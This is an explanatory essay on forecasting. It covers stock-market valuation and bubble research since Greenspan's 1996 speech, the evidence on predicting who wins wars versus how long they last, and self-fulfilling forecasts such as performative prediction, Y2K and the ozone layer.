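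Suppose an investor treated the question as a forecast and sold the index short on the day of the speech. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. Until they return the shares, they must pay the lender any dividends, which came to about 16 index points a year.

| | 5 December 1996 | 24 March 2000 (peak) | 9 October 2002 (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 at the close | 744 | 1,527 | 777 |
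| Dividends since the speech | 0 | about 52 | about 92 |
| Short seller's loss, before interest | 0 | 112% | 17% |
| Interest on cash since the speech | 0 | about 17% | about 29% |

By the peak, the short seller had lost more than the position's original value. The index then halved, but even at its 2002 low it was slightly above its level on the day of the speech. If the broker had passed on all the interest earned on the proceeds of the sale, the short seller would have been about 12% ahead at that low, after nearly six years. To hold the position that long, he would have needed enough money to cover the earlier losses.

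Whether the market fell as feared depends on the index and the deadline. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies, rose from about 1,300 to 5,049 and then dropped to about 1,114, below its 1996 level. Central Banking's *Letter published in the Financial Times* says that the Nasdaq rose nearly sixfold, but that is closer to the rise in the narrower Nasdaq-100. The S&P 500 fell below 744 in the financial crisis, closing at 677 in March 2009. By then more than twelve years had passed, and shareholders had collected more than 200 points in dividends.

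### What a high price can predict

Two days before the speech, the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller had presented evidence to the Federal Reserve's board that shares were unusually expensive. Their measure divides the price of the index by its average earnings over the previous ten years, both adjusted for inflation. Averaging over ten years stops a single boom or recession from distorting the ratio. At the end of 1996 the ratio was about 28, compared with a historical average of about 15.

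If the ratio had fallen from 28 to 15 over ten years, that alone would have reduced returns by about 6 percentage points a year. With dividends of 2% and earnings growth of 2% a year, shareholders would have lost about 2% a year after inflation. But the ratio can fall without a crash if prices stand still while earnings grow. A high ratio is therefore a reason to expect poor returns, but not necessarily a crash.

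The effect of a high ratio on returns is small compared with the ups and downs of a single year. Over ten years the effect adds up, while good and bad years partly cancel out, so the ratio should predict long-term returns better than short-term ones. Researchers at the fund manager Vanguard reported in 2012 that the ratio explained about 40% of the variation in ten-year returns and was of little use over short periods. *The Dog That Did Not Bark* (Cochrane, 2007) gives similar figures for the dividend yield, which is a year's dividends divided by the price. The yield explains 4 to 7% of the variation in returns over one year and 30 to 60% over longer periods.

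Even when the ratio explains 40% of the variance in returns, the range of possible returns is still wide. The remaining 60% of the variance leaves 77% of the original spread (the square root of 0.6), so someone who knows the ratio has a typical error only 23% smaller than someone who always forecasts the average.

In a 1998 article based on their presentation, Campbell and Shiller calculated that past patterns implied large falls in real share prices and real returns close to zero over the next ten years. But shareholders earned nearly 6% a year after inflation from December 1996 to December 2006. The ratio was about 27 at the end of that period, so it had hardly moved towards its old average. The same method worked much better at the start of 2000, when the ratio was about 44. Shareholders lost about 3% a year after inflation over the following ten years.

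### The same evidence counted several times

Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, show that returns would appear more predictable over longer periods even if they were not predictable at all. Researchers usually calculate a five-year return starting in every year of their data, so the periods overlap and one unusual year appears in five of them. The dividend yield also changes slowly, with a correlation of about 0.95 between one year and the next. If a year of unusually high returns follows a high dividend yield, the yield was probably high in the preceding years too. That one coincidence will then look like five cases of high yields predicting high returns.

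The next table shows how strongly returns respond to the dividend yield, relative to the response over one year. The last column is the average from simulations in which returns were unpredictable.

| Period | Actual returns, 1926–2004 | Unpredictable returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| 3 years | 2.98 | 2.80 |
| 4 years | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| 5 years | 3.99 | 4.32 |

The actual pattern is almost exactly what chance would produce. The share of the variation explained also grows with the forecast horizon. Extending their formula to ten years gives an expected share about 6.6 times the one-year share. One of Cochrane's one-year estimates, 5.8%, would become about 38% without any extra evidence, close to the 40% that makes the long-range case look impressive.

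This argument shows that the ten-year results add very little to the one-year results. It doesn't prove that returns are unpredictable, because a small but real effect would grow in much the same way. The data from 1926 to 2004 also contain only seven decades that don't overlap. Quantpedia's *Problems with a Long Horizon Predictability* reproduces the abstract of a later paper by Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, which concludes that overlapping periods add only marginal information and that researchers have greatly overstated their statistical confidence.

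Another test of a ratio is whether it would have helped investors at the time. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal and Welch tested the usual predictors out of sample, using only data from before the period each forecast covered. They compared the forecasts with the average past return and found that none of the predictors would have helped. In an earlier paper on dividends, they traced whatever predictive power remained to two years, 1974 and 1975.

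Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, updated the test to the end of 2021 and added 29 newer predictors. More than a third of the new ones no longer worked even on the data used to fit them, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. A small number still performed reasonably well, but with 46 predictors, a few would probably look good by luck.

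Cochrane replies that when prices are high compared with dividends, the dividend yield can return to normal only if dividends grow unusually fast or prices grow unusually slowly. If returns were unpredictable, high prices would have to be followed by fast dividend growth. Cochrane found no sign of that in the American data. When he simulated markets with unpredictable returns, dividend growth looked this unpredictable in only 1 to 2% of the samples.

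He accepts that the forecasts do badly out of sample but argues that this is normal with so little data. In simulations where returns were predictable, the simulated forecasts did at least as badly as the actual ones 30 to 40% of the time. He treats the failures found by Goyal and Welch as a warning against using the ratios to time the market, not as proof that returns are unpredictable.

This is a good argument that high prices tend to precede low returns, as long as the ratio goes back to some normal level. But since 1996, the Campbell-Shiller ratio has been below its old average of 15 only for a few months around early 2009. An investor who waited for it to return to normal before buying shares would have missed most of the gains of the past thirty years. Low returns also don't prove that buyers made a mistake, since they may accept a lower return when shares seem less risky.

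### Crashes after very large rises

Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate known for his work on market efficiency, defines a bubble as an irrational rise in price that implies a predictable strong decline. He doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested whether it can be done, using American industries from 1926 to 2014. They selected industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by 100 percentage points. They counted a crash if the shares fell at least 40% from a peak within the next two years. They chose this deadline so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and claim to be right when it burst in 2000.

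They found 40 such rises, of which 21 ended in a crash. Over any two years, the average industry had only a 14% chance of one. They repeated the test on industries in other countries and with other sizes of rise:

| Rise over two years | Crashed, United States | Crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Crashes were therefore much more predictable than critics of the idea of bubbles might expect, but predicting a crash is different from predicting a low return. After a rise of 100%, the 21 American industries that crashed lost 42% on average over the next two years, while the other 19 gained 46%. The average return across all 40 was about zero, roughly the same as the market in those periods. After rises of 150%, returns were about 10 percentage points below the market over two years, but there were only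 15 American cases.

Even investors who bet only against industries that later crashed would have lost money at first, because prices in those industries rose another 30% on average before peaking about five months after the doubling. Precious metal shares rose another 107% in the late 1970s. In Germany, technology shares met the test in March 1998 and peaked 23 months later.

Crashes were more common when prices had accelerated, volatility had increased, companies had issued many new shares and the newest firms' shares had risen fastest. These signs also helped to predict returns, but not the date of the peak. Greenwood and colleagues adjusted their statistics for having tested many signs at once, but they still had few independent episodes to study. Four of their 40 American rises, for example, were parts of the technology boom of the late 1990s.

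Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, extended the industry test to 2024 and repeated it on data from 1871 to 1938. Again, the average industry neither rose nor fell much after a large rise, and crashes were more common than usual. Unlike Greenwood and colleagues, Goetzmann and colleagues also found that further booms became more likely. The two teams used different definitions, and Goetzmann and colleagues attributed most of their result to volatility, since an industry that has just doubled is likely to keep making large moves in either direction.

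The American market as a whole rose by at least 50% in three years in 394 cases. Within five years, it rose by the same amount again in 144 of them and lost the entire gain in 50. After a doubling in three years, full reversals were slightly more common than second booms, occurring in 10 of 65 cases compared with 7. A new case starts every month, so a single historical boom can account for many cases, and according to the study, these numbers are too small to use for calculating precise odds.

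Requiring a full reversal sets a demanding test. The S&P 500 had risen by more than 50% in the three years before Greenspan spoke, and it then doubled. It later halved but never returned to its level of late 1993, so this famous bubble would count as a further boom and not as a reversal.

### Why a price can stay too high

In 1997 Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why professional investors might fail to correct a price that they rightly believe is too high. Suppose clients give a fund manager $100 million to support a bet against shares that he believes are worth 50 each. He sells $100 million of the shares short at a price of 100. The price then rises to 130, and the fund loses $30 million.

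The bet is now more attractive, since the shares are overpriced by 80 instead of 50. But the clients can see only the loss, and some conclude that the manager was wrong. If they withdraw another $30 million, he has $40 million left to support a position worth $130 million. He has to buy back some of the shares, which pushes the price higher. Managers who foresee this make smaller bets, so the price can stay wrong for longer.

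Julian Robertson's hedge fund, Tiger Management, avoided technology shares in the late 1990s, and clients withdrew billions of dollars as those shares soared. On 30 March 2000, six days after the S&P 500 peaked, Robertson announced that he was closing the fund.

In 2003, Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier described a different obstacle that would remain even if clients were patient. In their model, professional investors discover one after another that shares are overpriced, and none of them knows how many others found out earlier. No single investor can bring the price down, but it collapses once enough of them have sold. Until then, shares keep rising faster than other investments, so investors who sell too early miss out on profit. Each investor therefore waits for a while after discovering the overpricing, and waits longer if they expect the others to wait too. Eventually the first to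 find out start to sell, and those who have waited too long still hold shares when the price collapses.

An investor can decide when to sell by comparing the extra return from staying invested with the expected loss from a crash. If overpriced shares earn 20 percentage points a year more than cash and a crash would wipe out 40% of their value, staying invested has the higher expected return as long as the hazard rate of a crash is below 50% a year. A well-informed investor may therefore hold shares that she expects to collapse. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed money for George Soros, lost heavily by betting against internet shares in 1999. He then bought technology shares and lost heavily again when they crashed in 2000.

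In this model, the date of the crash depends on what investors believe about one another, so they can't work it out by studying the companies. News that has little to do with the companies' value could set off the crash if it prompts many people to sell at once. If all investors learned the date, they would try to sell the day before, which would bring the crash forward.

Believers in efficient markets take that point further. The R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now* argues that a fall in prices must be generally unexpected, because otherwise it would already have happened. If everyone knew that an index at 100 would be at 60 in a year, nobody would pay 100 for it today, and it would drop to about 60 immediately.

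That argument is strong against a fall with a known date, but much weaker if the date is unknown. Suppose a market has a 20% chance each year of crashing by 40%. The expected loss is about 8% a year, and buyers may accept it if prices otherwise grow 8% a year faster than they would without that risk. A crash is certain to come eventually, but nobody can profit on average from knowing this. After about six and a half years without a crash, the extra growth alone would have raised the price by two-thirds, so a 40% fall would only return it to today's level. The chance that the crash takes at least that long is about one in four.

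Greenwood and colleagues mention recent evidence against bubbles that rest on such purely rational calculations. But their own average return of about zero shows the same difficulty, since an investor who correctly judged a crash more likely than not would still not have beaten the market on average.

### The dispute over AI shares

In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and that technology companies focused on AI looked especially expensive. The Campbell-Shiller ratio for the American market was then about 40, higher than at any time except around the peak of 2000. The Bank gave no date and didn't need one for its own purposes, because it can ask lenders to hold enough capital to survive a crash whenever it comes.

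Investors were still arguing about a bubble in September 2026, when Advisor Perspectives (2026), a website for financial advisers, cited the finding that only 21 of the 40 American industries that had boomed went on to crash. A crash therefore doesn't always follow a boom, but shareholders still have reason to worry, because 21 out of 40 is nearly four times the usual crash rate.

A forecaster applying these figures to AI has to decide which shares to count. The boom involves makers of chips, software and electrical equipment, which Greenwood and colleagues would treat as separate industries. If several of these industries passed the test at once, they would probably rise or fall together, so they would provide little more evidence than one. The forecaster also needs a threshold and a deadline, such as an index of chip makers falling 40% from its peak within two years.

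The dispute over share prices is also separate from the dispute over what AI will be able to do. People who expected the internet to change the economy in 2000 were right, but the Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% and took until 2015 to pass its old peak. AI could likewise meet its supporters' expectations while investors in AI companies lose money, if they paid more for their shares than the companies' profits can justify.

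A saver who believes that a crash is likely can hold fewer shares. If she moves a fifth of her savings into cash and shares then double, she ends up with 10% less than if she had kept everything in shares, ignoring interest. If shares instead fall by half, she ends up with 20% more. She can hold this position for years while she waits for a fall, whereas a short seller may run out of money first.

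## Is it easier to forecast who wins a war than how long it lasts?

Generals and politicians often claim that the stronger side will win a war in the end, although nobody can say when. This resembles the investor's claim about an expensive market. A sensible argument for it is that populations, factories and armies change slowly, and anyone can count them before the fighting starts. The length of a war depends on accidents of battle and on how much the losing side is prepared to suffer, which are much harder to measure. If the argument is right, people should be better at forecasting who wins a war than how long it lasts.

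### How often does the stronger side win?

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger. He measured power by multiplying a side's armed forces by its population. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times the weaker side's. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a reading note on his later book, gives the results by period:

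| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 80% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% |
| All | 198 | 71% |

Someone who always picked the stronger side to win would have been right 71% of the time overall, but no more than half the time since 1950. A forecaster in 1950 could have used 155 past wars to give the stronger side a 77% chance of winning each future war. Over the next fifty years, those forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

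Arreguín-Toft explains the weaker side's victories by strategy. Strong armies usually win when both sides fight the same way, such as when two armies meet in open battle. When the weaker side avoided battle and fought as guerrillas, it won 63% of the time in his data. This pattern is hard to use in a forecast because the forecaster first has to guess how each side will fight. Andrew Mack's older explanation, which Arreguín-Toft thinks is incomplete, is that the weaker side is fighting for survival while the stronger side can withdraw without risking its own.

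In both explanations, who wins depends on how long the war lasts. Suppose a strong army has a 3% chance each month of defeating its enemy, and a 1% chance of giving up because its public has lost patience. It will win 75% of the time, and the war will last 25 months on average. If the enemy moves into the mountains and cuts the 3% chance to 1%, the strong army will win only half the time, and the war will last 50 months on average. The strong army has as many soldiers and factories as before, but its public has more time to lose patience.

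Counting soldiers and factories also works badly in closer contests. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the standard measure of relative military power is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes between states end. A score they built from the same data with machine learning did about ten times better, so the data do contain useful information. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary of his argument, the military analyst Stephen Biddle thinks that no existing method of predicting military outcomes is empirically proven, including the old rule that an attacker needs three soldiers for each defender.

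Troop counts may be a poor guide to who wins a war partly because governments can use them too. A weak state that expects to lose quickly will often give in without a war. Many of the wars that do happen will therefore be ones in which the weaker side had some advantage that the count missed. Similarly, news is little help to investors in predicting a share's price once the price already reflects it.

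We might expect governments to start wars they can win. In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that, leaving out draws, democracies had won 93% of the wars they started, compared with 60% for dictatorships. They argue that elected leaders choose more carefully because they can lose office if they lose a war. But the 93% is based on only about fifteen wars, so one or two more defeats would have lowered it noticeably.

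*How Initiators End Their Wars* (Slantchev, 2004) used a broader set of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991. The figures here come from Slantchev's slides for the study, *How Initiators End Their Wars?* (Slantchev, 2003). The state that started the war won outright in 26 cases, made gains in 37, made concessions in 30 and was defeated in 11, so it came out ahead in 61% of the wars. Slantchev's model placed about 60% of the wars in the right one of these four groups, while always guessing "gains" would have been right for 36%. His table implies that the model correctly predicted whether the state that started the war would come out ahead in 85 of the 104 wars, or 82%.

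That is a clear improvement on 61%, but the model uses each side's rate of losses during the fighting, which isn't known before a war starts. Slantchev also tested the model on the same wars he had used to fit it. A general with only pre-war information would probably do worse.

### How large are the errors in length?

Slantchev predicted the length of each war from conditions before it began. His errors were large compared with the wars themselves:

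| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Actual length | 13.9 months | 5.6 months |
| Predicted length | 8.6 months | 4.8 months |
| Size of the error | 10.3 months | 3.8 months |

One war lasted nearly eight years longer than predicted. Wars lasted longer on difficult terrain and when more states took part. The expected length was roughly three times as long when the armies were equal in size as when they were extremely unequal, and roughly half as long when the attacker was a democracy.

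Even with all these facts, the model leaves a lot of uncertainty about how long a war will last. For a war with a predicted median duration of six months, the fitted curve gives an 80% chance that it will last between about five weeks and 32 months. A government would need very different plans for a five-week war than for a 32-month one.

Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, found that strategy, terrain and military capabilities mattered more than the type of government. Mobilization and strategic surprise had little effect on average. Slantchev puts their model's average error at 13 months, but the accuracy figures Bennett and Stam first published contained mistakes. The corrected figures still show that the model does significantly better than a naive guess.

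Neither study proves that a war's length is harder to forecast than its outcome. Forecasting who will come out ahead means choosing between two answers, while forecasting the number of months means choosing among hundreds, so length would look harder to forecast even to someone equally informed about both. A fairer test would compare the first question with another that has two possible answers, such as whether the war will last more than six months, and would give both models only pre-war information.

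### War as a disagreement about who would win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when two sides disagree about their relative strength and end when they agree. Economists and political scientists have turned this idea into a theory of bargaining. Suppose countries A and B both want a territory, and war would cost each of them the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value. A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning the whole territory, so it will reject any offer below 70%. B thinks A has only a 40% chance, so it will offer at most 50%. No deal is acceptable to both, so they fight.

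Battles then teach both sides something. If A's estimate falls to 65% and B's rises to 50%, A will accept 55% and B will offer up to 60%, so they can make peace. In general, if p_A and p_B are the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are their costs, they have no acceptable deal as long as:

p_A − p_B > c_A + c_B

On this account, a war lasts as long as it takes to settle a disagreement about its outcome. The winner and the length should therefore be easy to forecast in the same wars. If one side is obviously stronger, any war should be short, and if the sides are evenly matched, it may be long and its winner hard to predict. Slantchev's finding that equal armies fight longer wars fits this theory. But equal armies might also fight longer because neither can defeat the other quickly, so the finding can't show that the theory is right.

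The theory also leaves out mistrust, a common obstacle to peace. Two sides may agree about who is stronger and still keep fighting, because neither trusts the other to keep a bargain. In that case a war can last long after its likely result has become clear.

### Four wars and their forecasts

The table compares well-known forecasts with what happened.

| War | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | Germany, 1914: France beaten in about six weeks | Germany lost after 4 years and 3 months |
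| Pacific War | Churchill, on hearing of Pearl Harbor: the Allies will win, length unknown | The Allies won after 3 years and 9 months |
| Afghanistan | US official, 11 August 2021: the Taliban could take Kabul within 90 days | They took it 4 days later |
| Ukraine | US general, February 2022: Kyiv could fall within 72 hours | Kyiv never fell, and the war continues |

In August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm told departing soldiers that they would be home before the leaves fell. French commanders also planned a rapid offensive. Some people correctly expected a long war. Lord Kitchener, the new British war minister, told his colleagues to prepare for at least three years. Helmuth von Moltke, the German army's commander, had warned the Kaiser years earlier that a war with France would be long and exhausting.

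Both sides expected to win, so one of them had to be wrong. If each had given itself a 75% chance, their average Brier score would have been 0.31 whoever won, again worse than answering 50%. The bargaining account fits this case well, because the two confident governments disagreed about a great deal and took four years to settle it.

Many people, including some in Japan, foresaw the outcome of the war in the Pacific. The American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's. In the summer of 1941, a Japanese government institute simulated a war and concluded that Japan would win at first, then run short of resources and lose. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow.

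In an account published in 1950, Winston Churchill wrote that on the night of the attack he knew the war was won, but that "no man could tell" how long it would last or how it would end. The forecast he describes covers only who would win. It is weaker evidence than Yamamoto's warning because Churchill published it after he knew the result.

Both sides estimated the war's length poorly. In September 1941, General Sugiyama told Emperor Hirohito that operations in the South Pacific would take about three months. The emperor reminded him that in 1937 he had promised to finish the war in China in about a month, and that war was still going on. In September 1944, Allied leaders planned on defeating Japan 18 months after Germany, which would have meant November 1946. Japan surrendered in August 1945, after a Soviet attack and American atomic bombs, which very few of the planners had known about.

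American officials disagreed in 2021 about whether the Taliban would take Afghanistan, and those who expected a Taliban victory were right but thought it would take much longer than it did. Intelligence analysts reportedly concluded in June that the government could fall six months after American forces left. On 8 July, President Biden called it "highly unlikely" that the Taliban would overrun the whole country. The government fell two weeks before the last American forces left.

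The August forecast was literally correct, because four days is within 90, but it misled anyone who took it to mean there were three months for an evacuation. Once a few provincial capitals had surrendered, soldiers elsewhere had less reason to die for a government they expected to fall, so each surrender made the next more likely.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, General Mark Milley, the senior American military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian planners allowed about ten days for the main operation, according to documents that British and Ukrainian researchers later studied. Both estimates assumed that the Russian army was capable and that Ukrainian resistance would be weak. Those assumptions were wrong, so the forecasts were wrong about who would win as well as how long the war would last.

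### What counts as winning?

By early December 2026, Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine had lasted about 1,740 days. That is longer than roughly 93% of wars between states from 1823 to 2003, judging by *Durations of wars* (2026), a self-described amateur's analysis on freerangestats.info. The front has changed very little in two years, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*. President Volodymyr Zelensky offered to stop fighting along that line on 29 November, but Russia still demands more of the Donbas region. American-led talks in Abu Dhabi that month produced no concrete agreement.

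*Soha's Nga*, a Vietnamese news analysis, attributes the deadlock partly to each side's belief that more fighting could bring better terms, as the bargaining account predicts. It also says Kyiv fears that a ceasefire without security guarantees would only give Russia time to regroup. This distrust could keep the war going even if both sides agreed about the battlefield.

Some current forecasts include a date. Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026) name a year in the title of *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*, but if the war does end that year, they can say that the approach had changed. In *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* (2026), The New Voice of Ukraine cites a New York Times report that Putin intends to fight at least until the end of winter.

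According to LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?*, Russia would hold about a fifth of Ukraine if the war stopped on the present line, including Crimea, which it annexed in 2014. Someone who forecast a Russian victory in 2022 could claim to have been right because of the captured land. But Russia set out to take Kyiv and control the whole country, and by that standard it would have failed. Ukraine could likewise count its survival as a victory or its lost territory as a defeat. A forecaster who didn't define "win" in 2022 can choose whichever definition matches the outcome.

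Smaller conflicts also leave room to choose who won. After four days of fighting in May 2025, India and Pakistan both claimed success. Arreguín-Toft (2007) wrote in *How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys* that, judging by history, Iraq's insurgents were likely to win. A grader could mark that forecast right or wrong. American troops left in 2011, but the government they had defended survived. Militants who had grown out of the insurgency took Mosul in 2014 and lost it three years later.

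The American war with Iran shows how an estimate of length can turn into an open-ended forecast of victory. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026. President Trump initially projected that it would last "four to five weeks" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Vows 'Whatever It Takes' on Iran as Conflict Widens*, 2026). Two weeks later, one of his aides said the Pentagon's estimate was four to six weeks (Fortune, 2026). The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but Trump declared the ceasefire over in July (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026).

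On 22 November the United States was still blockading Iran, and the two countries had no final deal. If a blockade counts as war, the conflict had lasted 267 days, more than six times the top of the Pentagon's range. On day 74, a freerangestats.info forecast based on past wars gave a median total length of 261 days and an 80% range of 95 to 1,752 days. This simple base rate was closer than the official estimates, but it was calculated after the war had already outlasted them.

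In The National's *US and Iran could still reach deal, says Egyptian Foreign Minister* (2026), Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, says the administration expects to win by using the blockade to weaken Iran's economy until "eventually it'll come out with its hands up". Sullivan is a critic of the administration, but if his paraphrase is fair, it has replaced a forecast of a few weeks with an open-ended one. Officials could also make a forecast of victory come true by changing the aim. According to PolitiFact (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the mission in March as destroying Iran's missile threat and navy and keeping it from nuclear weapons. Officials could later declare victory at any time by counting only the ships sunk.

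### When is the winner easier to forecast?

The Pacific War best supports the claim that a war's winner is easier to forecast than its length. The United States had a huge material advantage and a government determined to use it, and Japan could not stop it from building more ships and aircraft. The Allies also had several ways to win, including blockade, bombing and invasion, so forecasting their victory didn't depend on the atomic bomb. In Afghanistan, the outcome was also easier to foresee than the date, because the government relied on foreign support that was about to end.

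Few wars are as unequal as the Pacific War, and few combatants depend on one outside ally as much as the Afghan government did. In 1914 the two alliances were close enough in strength for both to expect victory. In 2022 the gap in resources was large, but analysts misjudged how well each side would use them. In many wars since 1950, the stronger side could have kept fighting but chose to leave. A forecast that the stronger side will eventually win also assumes that it will keep fighting for as long as victory takes, so it depends on a judgement about time even when it gives no date.

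## What if the forecast itself changes what happens?

Afghan soldiers surrendered in 2021 partly because they expected their government to fall, and their surrender helped bring it down. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A self-fulfilling forecast starts out false, and people make it true by acting on it. Merton adds that the prophet will then cite events as proof of having been right all along.

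A self-defeating forecast leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy". His example, in a 1936 article, was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Merton thought the forecast had slowed this trend by encouraging workers to organise. A grader who checks only whether the event happened will therefore give the bank rumour too much credit and may give Marx too little.

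### A forecast that comes true despite the reaction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts could not be reliable, because people would act on them and change the result. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people act on it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts the same year.

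Suppose a town would have 100 flu deaths this winter if its health officer published no forecast. If she publishes a forecast of f deaths, people take more care, and the number of deaths falls to 100/(1 + f/25). A forecast of 100 is correct if she keeps it private, but if she publishes it, only 20 people die. If she publishes 20 instead, people take less care and 56 die. For her published forecast to come true, it must satisfy f = 100/(1 + f/25), which gives f² + 25f = 2,500, or f ≈ 39.

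| Published forecast | Deaths if people believe it | Deaths if people react to half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 56 | 71 |
| 39 | 39 | 56 |
| 50 | 33 | 50 |
| 100 | 20 | 33 |

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why such a number must exist. Deaths in the town can only range from 0 to 100. If she publishes 0, the death toll can't be lower, and if she publishes 100, it can't be higher. As long as a small change in the forecast never makes the toll jump, the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 100.

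The health officer may still be unable to find that number because, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, she would need to know how much people will believe her. If they react as though she had published half the figure, the correct forecast is 50 deaths, and publishing 39 leads to 56. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

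There may also be no correct forecast when people's response changes abruptly instead of gradually. Drivers may avoid a road that is forecast to be jammed, leaving it clear, or all crowd onto it if it is forecast to be clear. Giving a probability doesn't always help. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a jam, but the police divert lorries whenever the published chance is 50% or more, which cuts the true chance to 20%. Any published chance below 50% is then wrong because the true chance is 60%, and any of 50% or more is wrong because the true chance is 20%.

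The radio station could avoid this problem by choosing its forecast at random. If it says 49% on three days out of four and 50% on the fourth, jams will happen on half the days, which is close to the average forecast. But the forecasts would be useless to a driver, because a jam is three times as likely when the station says 49% as when it says 50%.

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem performative prediction, after *Performative Prediction* (2020) by Perdomo and colleagues. The paper shows that a model repeatedly retrained on data its own predictions have changed will settle down if the data don't respond too strongly. Similarly, if the health officer always publishes the previous winter's deaths, the totals run 100, 20, 56, 31, 45 and so on towards 39. With a much sharper reaction, such as 100/(1 + (f/25)³), they would swing between 100 and about 2 for ever, although a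 forecast of 32 would be correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can efficiently learn forecasts that match outcomes on average, even if a small change in the forecast can make people's response jump, as long as they may choose their forecasts at random.

However, matching the outcome isn't always a good aim. In one of Perdomo's examples, the true chance of an event is always one percentage point away from whatever probability the forecaster announces. A well-calibrated forecaster who stays near 50% gets a Brier score of about 0.25, while one who announces 0% gets a better score, 0.01, because the announcement makes the event very unlikely. According to a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can gain by making the outcome more predictable, even if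 the forecast is somewhat less honest.

The health officer has a more serious problem. If she publishes a forecast of 39 deaths, she will be right, but publishing 100 would save another 19 lives and make her look wrong. She can avoid the choice by saying that 100 people will die if nobody changes their behaviour, which is true and may frighten people just as much.

### The year-2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent at least $300 billion on the problem, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or whether there was never going to be one.

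The fault was real. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Some errors got through the repairs. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The best evidence that the Y2K bug would not have caused a disaster comes from countries and businesses that did little to fix it. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses made no repairs. On the first working day of 2000, the government agency that supports small firms received only about 40 calls about the bug, none of them critical.

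These comparisons aren't entirely fair. Countries that spent little often depended less on computers, and they benefited from corrected software that American suppliers had already paid to develop. A small shop can also fix a faulty invoice by hand, which isn't possible for a large bank with millions of accounts. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much damage the repairs prevented. They were probably necessary in banks and other large organisations, but if unrepaired computers had been likely to bring down whole economies, Italy should have had far more trouble.

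Some forecasters can't use the repairs as an excuse. In 1998 the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe global recession caused by the Y2K bug at 70%, and his forecast included the effect of any repairs. The world economy grew by more than 4% in 2000, so his Brier score was 0.49, about twice what he would have got by answering 50%.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit these chemicals, and they later banned almost all of them. Ozone loss stopped getting worse, and the hole over Antarctica should close by about 2066, according to a 2022 assessment backed by the United Nations.

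Here researchers can estimate what would have happened without action, because they know the chemistry and can measure each step. In 2009 Newman and colleagues modeled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. That world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. In 2015 Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013.

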